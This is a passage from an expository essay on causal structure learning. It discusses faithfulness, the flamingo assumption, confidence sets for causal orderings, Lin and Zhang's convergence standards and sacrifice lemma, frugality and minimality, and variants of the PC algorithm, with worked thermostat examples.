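He and Mayo-Wilson later proved that a slightly stronger version is enough, in which no linear combination of the noise terms has a Gaussian component. They call a faithful model that meets this condition a "flamingo", short for "faithful linear acyclic model with no Gaussian components". If we know that there is an effect in a flamingo model with hidden common causes, its direction is again statistically decidable. Without that knowledge, the question of whether there is an effect, and in which direction, is progressively solvable. The proof also needs a known upper limit on the number of hidden variables, though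 this limit can be enormous.

The assumption is easier to defend than it sounds. A variable with a Gaussian component can take values of any size, but masses, incomes and populations all have limits, and any combination of bounded noise terms is bounded too. If we take these limits seriously, the assumption holds almost everywhere.

However, it does not guarantee that a method will ever give an answer in practice. If we take the direct model with bounded U₁ and U₂ and cut off the Gaussian parts of the noise at ten standard deviations, the model meets the flamingo assumption. A Gaussian variable strays that far less than once in 10²² draws, so no sample that anyone could collect would reveal the cut. A hidden-cause model with similar cuts would look the same. A method whose chance of error is at most 5% in both models can therefore report each direction at most about 5% of the time, so at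 any realistic sample size it must suspend judgement at least about 90% of the time.

The flamingo assumption therefore protects against wrong arrows but does not guarantee that a method will draw any arrows. It is most useful when the noise is visibly far from Gaussian, for example when it takes only a few values or has sharp limits that the data often reach.

### Reporting every order the data allow

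A decision procedure for a single arrow can suspend judgement. With many variables, a researcher may want to know which parts of the causal order are settled and which are still open. For this purpose, Samuel Wang, Mladen Kolar and Mathias Drton proposed a method in *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (2023) that returns every order the data do not rule out.

For a given order, the method predicts each variable from those before it and tests whether the prediction errors are independent of those earlier variables. In the true order the errors are the noise, so they should pass. In models where the distribution determines the order, a wrong order leaves some dependence that the tests will detect with a large enough sample. The method keeps every order that passes. With tests at the 5% level, the probability that this set contains the true order is at least 95% in the large-sample limit.

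Suppose only two of the six possible orders of the variables A, B and C survive, A-B-C and A-C-B. The researcher can report that neither B nor C affects A, and leave open whether B affects C or the reverse. She can also estimate an effect under each surviving order and report a range that covers all the estimates, so that the range reflects her uncertainty about the order.

These sets avoid some errors that a single estimated graph would invite. For two correlated variables in a linear Gaussian model, both causal orders pass the tests at any sample size, so the set would normally contain both, and the researcher would not report a direction that she later had to reverse.

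The 95% guarantee is weaker than statistical decidability in one respect, because it holds only in the limit of large samples, and the sample size at which it becomes accurate may depend on the unknown model. It also leaves a chance of up to 5% of excluding the true order, however large the sample. To converge to the truth, a researcher would have to make the tests stricter as the sample grows, as the inquirer with two coins does when she flags a biased one.

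The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If there are, every order may fail, and the researcher can tell from the empty set that the assumptions are wrong. But the true order may also fail while a false one passes. In Genin's hidden-cause model, only the order that puts X before Y leaves independent remainders. The set would then end up containing only that order, which is wrong, and more data would not correct it unless the sample were large enough to reveal the tiny repairs.

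## Can a preference for sparse causal graphs be justified without assuming faithfulness?

The PC algorithm's guarantees depend on faithfulness, so a researcher who doubts faithfulness may wonder why she should use the algorithm. In *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, Lin and Zhang (2020) try to give her a reason that relies on the Markov condition but not on faithfulness. Their paper is the final version of *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem* and proves more than that draft did.

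### Every method fails somewhere

Lin and Zhang consider variables with finitely many values, so let us simplify the house with the thermostat. The window is open or shut, the heating is on or off, and the room is warm or cold. The window is open half the time. The heating is on 80% of the time when the window is open and 20% of the time when it is shut. The chance that the room is warm depends on both:

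| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Window shut | 90% | 50% |
| Window open | 70% | 10% |

With the window shut, the room is warm with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. With the window open, the probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The two effects of the window cancel, so the window and the temperature are independent.

As before, a rival model in which the window and the temperature are independent causes of the heating produces exactly the same data. If someone switched the heating off by hand, the room would be warm 30% of the time in the house and 58% in the rival model.

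The two graphs are not Markov equivalent, so a method should return different answers for them. But the two models generate the same distribution of data, so every method fails to converge in at least one of them. The same holds for every other pair like this, so the researcher has to choose in which models her method will fail.

Standard algorithms fail in the house and succeed in the rival. The usual defence is that exact cancellations have measure zero, so these algorithms fail only in a negligible set of models. Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, replies that the same is true of infinitely many other methods. For example, a standard algorithm can be altered to return the graph that links all three variables whenever the observed frequencies are within a slowly shrinking distance of those in the table. The altered method succeeds in this house, fails in its rival, and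 eventually gives the same result as the standard algorithm in all other models. Its failures are therefore also negligible, so the measure-zero argument gives no reason to prefer the standard algorithm to the altered one.

### Three standards that a method can meet

Lin and Zhang look for the strongest kind of convergence that some method can achieve. They call two models close if they have the same graph and give nearly the same probability to every event. Models with different graphs are always at least some fixed distance apart. Three standards use this notion of distance or the set of models in which a method converges:

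- A method converges *almost everywhere* if every region of models, however small, contains a smaller region in which the method always converges to the truth.
- It converges on a *maximal domain* if no other method converges wherever it does and in at least one further model. In Schulte's terms, no other method dominates it.
- It converges with *local uniformity* if, around each model in which it converges, there is some distance within which a single sample size makes its chance of error small in every model.

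Lin compares local uniformity to Robert Nozick's idea that someone who knows a truth would still have believed it if it had been true in a slightly different way. Small changes in the boiler or the weather might alter the probabilities without altering what causes what, and a good method should still find the right graph.

The altered method is not locally uniform. It succeeds in the house but fails in some other houses, as close to it as we like, whose effects also cancel. Extending the exception to all the cancelling houses nearby would make the method fail throughout a region of models with the rival's graph, so it would no longer converge almost everywhere.

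### The theorem

A model is *minimal*, in Pearl's sense, if no other graph that fits its distribution entails all the independences the true graph entails and more. The house is not minimal, because its graph entails no independences while the rival's graph entails one that holds. Call a model *unambiguously minimal* if it is minimal and all minimal graphs for its distribution are Markov equivalent. Every faithful model is unambiguously minimal.

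Lin and Zhang prove the following for any finite set of variables with finitely many values, given random samples and the Markov condition:

- Some method converges almost everywhere, on a maximal domain and with local uniformity.
- Every such method finds the right group of Markov equivalent graphs in every unambiguously minimal model, and so in every faithful one.
- Every such method fails in every model that is not minimal.
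- In each of the remaining models, some of these methods succeed and others fail.

No method converges everywhere, and none is uniformly consistent. This combination of standards is the strongest that a method can achieve among the nine that Lin and Zhang compare.

Their proof constructs a method that first tests every possible conditional independence among the variables. It then lists the groups of graphs so that each group comes before any group that entails only some of its independences, as Genin's progressive method also does. Finally, it returns the first group on the list whose independences have all passed their tests. In the house example, the rival's group comes before the group that links everything, and its one independence passes, so the method returns it.

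### The sacrifice lemma

Lin and Zhang call the key step in the proof the sacrifice lemma, and it explains why a method has to fail in the house. Suppose that a method converges almost everywhere and with local uniformity, and that it also finds the right group in the house. By local uniformity, there is a distance *r* such that the method succeeds in every model within *r* of the house. We can take *r* small enough that all these models have the house's graph. Now construct three more models:

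1. **Change the graph.** Keep the house's distribution but use the rival's graph. This is the rival model.
2. **Change the distribution slightly.** Because the method converges almost everywhere, it succeeds in some model that has the rival's graph and lies within *r* of the rival. Let P′ be the distribution of that model. Given data from P′, the method settles on the rival's group.
3. **Change the graph back.** Keep P′ but use the house's graph. This is a possible model, because a graph that links every pair of variables can produce any distribution.

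The model in step 3 is as far from the house as the model in step 2 is from the rival, which is less than *r*. The method must therefore settle on the house's group in this model. But the data come from P′, so it settles on the rival's group. This contradiction shows that the method cannot succeed in the house.

The same argument does not work against the rival, because step 3 would require the rival's graph to produce a slightly altered version of the house's distribution. After most alterations the effects no longer cancel, so the rival's graph cannot produce the result. The house's graph can produce every distribution the rival's can, but not the other way round. The same asymmetry made one hypothesis simpler than another in the raven problem, and here it forces the method to choose the simpler graph.

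The lemma applies to every model that is not minimal, but it shows only where a method must fail. If the method's domain is maximal, it must also succeed in every faithful model. Suppose it failed in one. We could alter it to test every independence, return that model's group if exactly that model's independences pass, and otherwise proceed as before. The altered method would succeed in that model. It would also succeed wherever the original did, because the original succeeds only in minimal models and no other group is minimal for that pattern of independences. The original's domain would therefore not be maximal.

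### Should a method achieve the best that is achievable?

The theorem describes what the best methods do. To conclude that researchers should use them, Lin adds the premise that a good method must meet the highest achievable standard.

In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) applies this premise to scientific inference in general and uses it to answer Carnap's complaint, which resembles Salmon's, that convergence implies nothing about the short run. In the raven problem, the bold method converges and is also *stable*, meaning that once it has the true answer it never gives it up.

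Together, these two requirements forbid an ornithologist who has seen only black ravens from answering "some raven is not black". If she kept seeing only black ravens, she would have to drop that answer, even though it might be true. A standard for the whole course of inquiry therefore rules out a particular answer now.

Lin's *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (2022) applies the same approach when the ornithologist no longer assumes that a nonblack raven, if one exists, would eventually turn up. Two situations with different true answers can then produce the same data, as the house and its rival do.

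The premise is justified only if the ranking of standards behind it is correct, and Lin leaves open which ranking is correct. Suppose a researcher cares most about never settling on a false graph. Whenever the data contain an independence, a denser graph with cancelling effects could also have produced them, so she must suspend judgement. She will then never report a missing link and will fail to converge to the true graph in every model that has one, which means giving up convergence almost everywhere. Lin and Zhang's theorem shows that she loses this kind of convergence, but not that she is wrong to accept the loss.

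### Testing the standards

The theorem depends on treating models with different graphs as far apart. If distance depended only on the distributions, the house and its rival would be at distance zero, and no method could be uniformly right around either. Nor could a locally uniform method succeed in any other model with a missing link, because a denser graph can always produce the same distribution. Lin and Zhang's choice is reasonable if small disturbances change probabilities and not causes. Any measure of distance between the graphs gives the same theorem, so the choice is also less arbitrary than it may look.

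Convergence almost everywhere also gives every graph equal weight. A physiologist who expects organisms to keep themselves in balance might always report that every pair of variables is linked. Her method would succeed in every model that links them all, including those with exact cancellations. It would fail in every model with a missing link, and these models do not form a negligible set, even if she thinks they are very unlikely. The lemma does not apply if she can exclude them. Similarly, the owner of the house knows that the window affects the temperature directly, which rules out the rival, so a method can succeed in the house.

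**Maximality.** *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) adapts an example from Pearl in which someone tosses two fair coins. A bell rings with probability 0.2 if they match and 0.8 if they do not. Each coin is independent of the bell, since the bell rings half the time whichever way that coin lands. The probabilities are symmetrical among the three variables, so any one of them could be the joint effect of the other two. Three groups of graphs, each with two links, therefore fit equally well.

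A method with a maximal domain eventually has to settle on one of the three, even when the data give no reason to prefer one. If it never did, we could add an exception that returns one of them for these particular frequencies, and the method would succeed in one more model without losing any.

Dropping this requirement would change little. A method that converges almost everywhere and with local uniformity still fails in every model that is not minimal, and it fails in at most a negligible set of faithful models. A cautious researcher could accept most of the theorem without guessing about the coins.

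When causally linked variables are pairwise independent, the PC algorithm does worse than guessing, because it removes every link at its first step and concludes that no variable affects any other. Lin and Zhang's argument therefore supports requiring an algorithm to succeed in faithful models, but does not show that PC is among the best methods.

The sacrifice lemma holds for variables of any kind, but Lin and Zhang's proof that some method meets all three standards covers only variables with finitely many values. They conjecture that the result extends to linear Gaussian models. It is less clear that any method could meet all three standards for continuous variables in general, because conditional independence has no consistent test without further assumptions, as Boeken and colleagues showed. If the highest achievable standard is lower for such variables, methods may need different properties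 to meet it.

Local uniformity guarantees that, for each model in which the method succeeds, one sample size is enough for all models within some distance of it. Both the distance and the sample size depend on the true model, so the researcher cannot calculate them in advance.

Suppose the chance of a warm room with the window shut and the heating on is 95% instead of 90%. The room is now warm 59% of the time with the window shut and 58% with it open, so the effects no longer cancel exactly. The tests in Lin and Zhang's proof treat two variables as independent if an estimated measure of their dependence is below 1/*n*^(1/4), where *n* is the number of observations. Here the true measure is 0.01. With a million observations the cutoff is about 0.03, so the method returns the rival's group. It switches to the right group only after about 100 million observations, when the cutoff falls below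 0.01. An ordinary test would detect the dependence with about 80,000 observations, so a method with better cutoffs would switch much sooner, but it too would give no warning before the switch.

### Sparse in what sense?

The theorem favours graphs that entail more independences, which is not quite the same as favouring graphs with fewer links. In the house example, the window cools the room only by creating a draught, which exactly offsets the extra heating. The true graph has four links. A second graph with five links also fits. It links every pair of variables except the window and the temperature, with the heating and the draught as colliders between those two, and it entails only that the window and the temperature are independent.

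Neither graph entails all the independences that the other entails. Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer (2016) point out in *Weakening faithfulness* that both satisfy Pearl's minimality, so under Lin and Zhang's theorem a method may settle on either.

*Frugality*, a condition introduced by Malcolm Forster, Garvesh Raskutti, Reuben Stern and Naftali Weinberger, settles the matter in favour of the four-link graph. It says that the true graph has as few links as any graph that fits the distribution. A much weaker condition is *SGS-minimality*, named after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, which says that removing arrows from the true graph always leaves a graph that does not fit. Jiji Zhang compared SGS-minimality, Pearl's minimality and faithfulness in 2013 and found that SGS-minimality is weaker than Pearl's condition. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) places frugality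 above both forms of minimality. Faithfulness is stronger still. The examples so far show the order:

| Model | SGS-minimal | Pearl-minimal | Frugal | Faithful | A method that meets all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House without a cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must succeed |
| House with a draught, paths cancel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | May succeed |
| Same data, produced by the five-link graph | Yes | Yes | No | No | May succeed |
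| Original house, effects cancel | Yes | No | No | No | Must fail |
| Any house with an extra arrow of zero effect | No | No | No | No | Must fail |

A frugal method can meet all three of Lin and Zhang's standards. A group that entails all the independences of another and more always has fewer links, so the researcher can list the groups from fewest links to most and have the method work down the list. But she would do equally well by those standards if she put the five-link graph before the four-link one, so she needs a further reason to prefer the four-link graph, such as a belief that causes are sparse.

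Sparseness can also be measured by counting a model's parameters instead of its links. In a linear Gaussian model each link corresponds to one parameter, so the two measures agree. For variables with finitely many values they can disagree. Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*, gives an example in which contraceptive pills, diabetes, smoking and pregnancy all affect the risk of a stroke. If each variable is yes-or-no, the model needs 16 probabilities for stroke alone, one for each combination of its four causes. If four links instead go into two variables, two into each, those variables need only eight probabilities in total. Lam proves that a graph with more links can therefore need fewer parameters than one with fewer links that fits the same distribution.

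This matters in practice because many algorithms that score whole graphs penalise the number of parameters, while others penalise the number of links. If faithfulness fails, or nearly fails, the two kinds of algorithm can prefer different graphs. Lam thinks that when we know nothing else about the variables, it is unclear which graph is the better hypothesis.

### The part of faithfulness that data can test

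Data can reveal some failures of faithfulness, as in the house with the draught, and Zhang and Spirtes use this to reduce the assumption that the PC algorithm needs. They separate out two consequences of faithfulness:

- *Adjacency-faithfulness*: linked variables are dependent, whatever other variables we hold fixed. The algorithm relies on this when it removes links.
- *Orientation-faithfulness*: suppose A and C are both linked to B but not to each other. If B is a collider, A and C are dependent whenever we hold B fixed, alone or with other variables. If B is not a collider, they are dependent whenever we do not hold B fixed. The algorithm relies on this when it draws arrows.

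If adjacency-faithfulness holds, data can test orientation-faithfulness. Suppose A and C are each adjacent to B but not to each other. The Markov condition then guarantees that A and C are independent conditional on some set of variables. At least one such set excludes B if B is a collider (a direct effect of both A and C), and at least one includes B if it is not. Orientation-faithfulness adds that every such set excludes B in the first case and includes it in the second. It therefore fails exactly when some of these sets include B and others don't, which a researcher can check without knowing the graph.

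In the house with the draught, one separating set is empty and another contains both the heating and the draught. PC uses only the first set it finds, the empty one, and so wrongly makes the heating a collider. Conservative PC, a variant that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also tested, checks further sets and does not decide whether the heating is a collider, because only some of them contain it.

If we already know the links, the extra check also gives a guarantee for finite samples. PC wrongly reports a collider when it misses a weak dependence between A and C. Because that dependence can be arbitrarily weak, no sample size bounds the chance of this error. Conservative PC reports a collider only if it also finds that A and C are dependent with B held fixed. If B is not a collider, that finding is a false alarm, and we can bound the chance of a false alarm at a fixed sample size. Zhang and Spirtes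 conclude that, given the right links, Conservative PC directs arrows with uniform consistency under the Markov condition alone. The links themselves are still hard to find, as the original house example shows.

Zhang and Spirtes also use this distinction to limit the argument from simplicity. If some graph is faithful to the distribution, it is simpler than any other graph that fits, so a preference for simplicity favors it. But simplicity gives no reason to think that a faithful graph exists, as the example of the coins and the bell shows. It can justify ignoring the failures of faithfulness that data cannot reveal, and Lin and Zhang's theorem implies that the best methods must fail in those cases.

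### Algorithms that assume less

PC can also lose a link when the graph has no triangles. Suppose an open window cools a sensor, the sensor controls the heating, and the heating warms the room by exactly as much as the window cools it. PC finds the window and the room temperature independent, removes the link between them and leaves a chain. The chain implies that they are also independent when we hold the heating fixed, but they are not. A method that checks how well the whole graph fits can therefore detect the missing link.

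Zhalama and colleagues combine PC and its conservative variant with GES, the algorithm that scores whole graphs. In their simulations, the combined algorithms made fewer errors than PC or GES at realistic sample sizes, even when faithfulness held. But there is no proof that these algorithms find the right group whenever a weaker assumption holds. Zhalama and colleagues conjecture that, at least in linear models, the data determine all the links if the model is SGS-minimal and no effects cancel within a triangle.

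Other papers change the assumption about links. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* allows two linked variables to look independent if a third variable reveals the dependence, as the second coin does for the first coin and the bell. *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (Sadeghi and Soo, 2022) allows hidden common causes and gives conditions, most of them testable from data, under which a broad class of algorithms returns the right group. It does not propose a specific algorithm.

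Searching directly for the graph with the fewest links makes the weakest assumptions, but the number of graphs to compare grows very quickly with the number of variables. Faster versions of the search move step by step from one graph to a sparser one. According to Lam, the developers of one such algorithm, GSP, thought it could be correct even without faithfulness. Lam and colleagues showed that when faithfulness fails, GSP can stop at a graph that satisfies Pearl's minimality but has more links than necessary. An algorithm that relies on a stronger assumption can run much faster, and Lam accepts that a researcher with little computing power may reasonably choose speed over accuracy.
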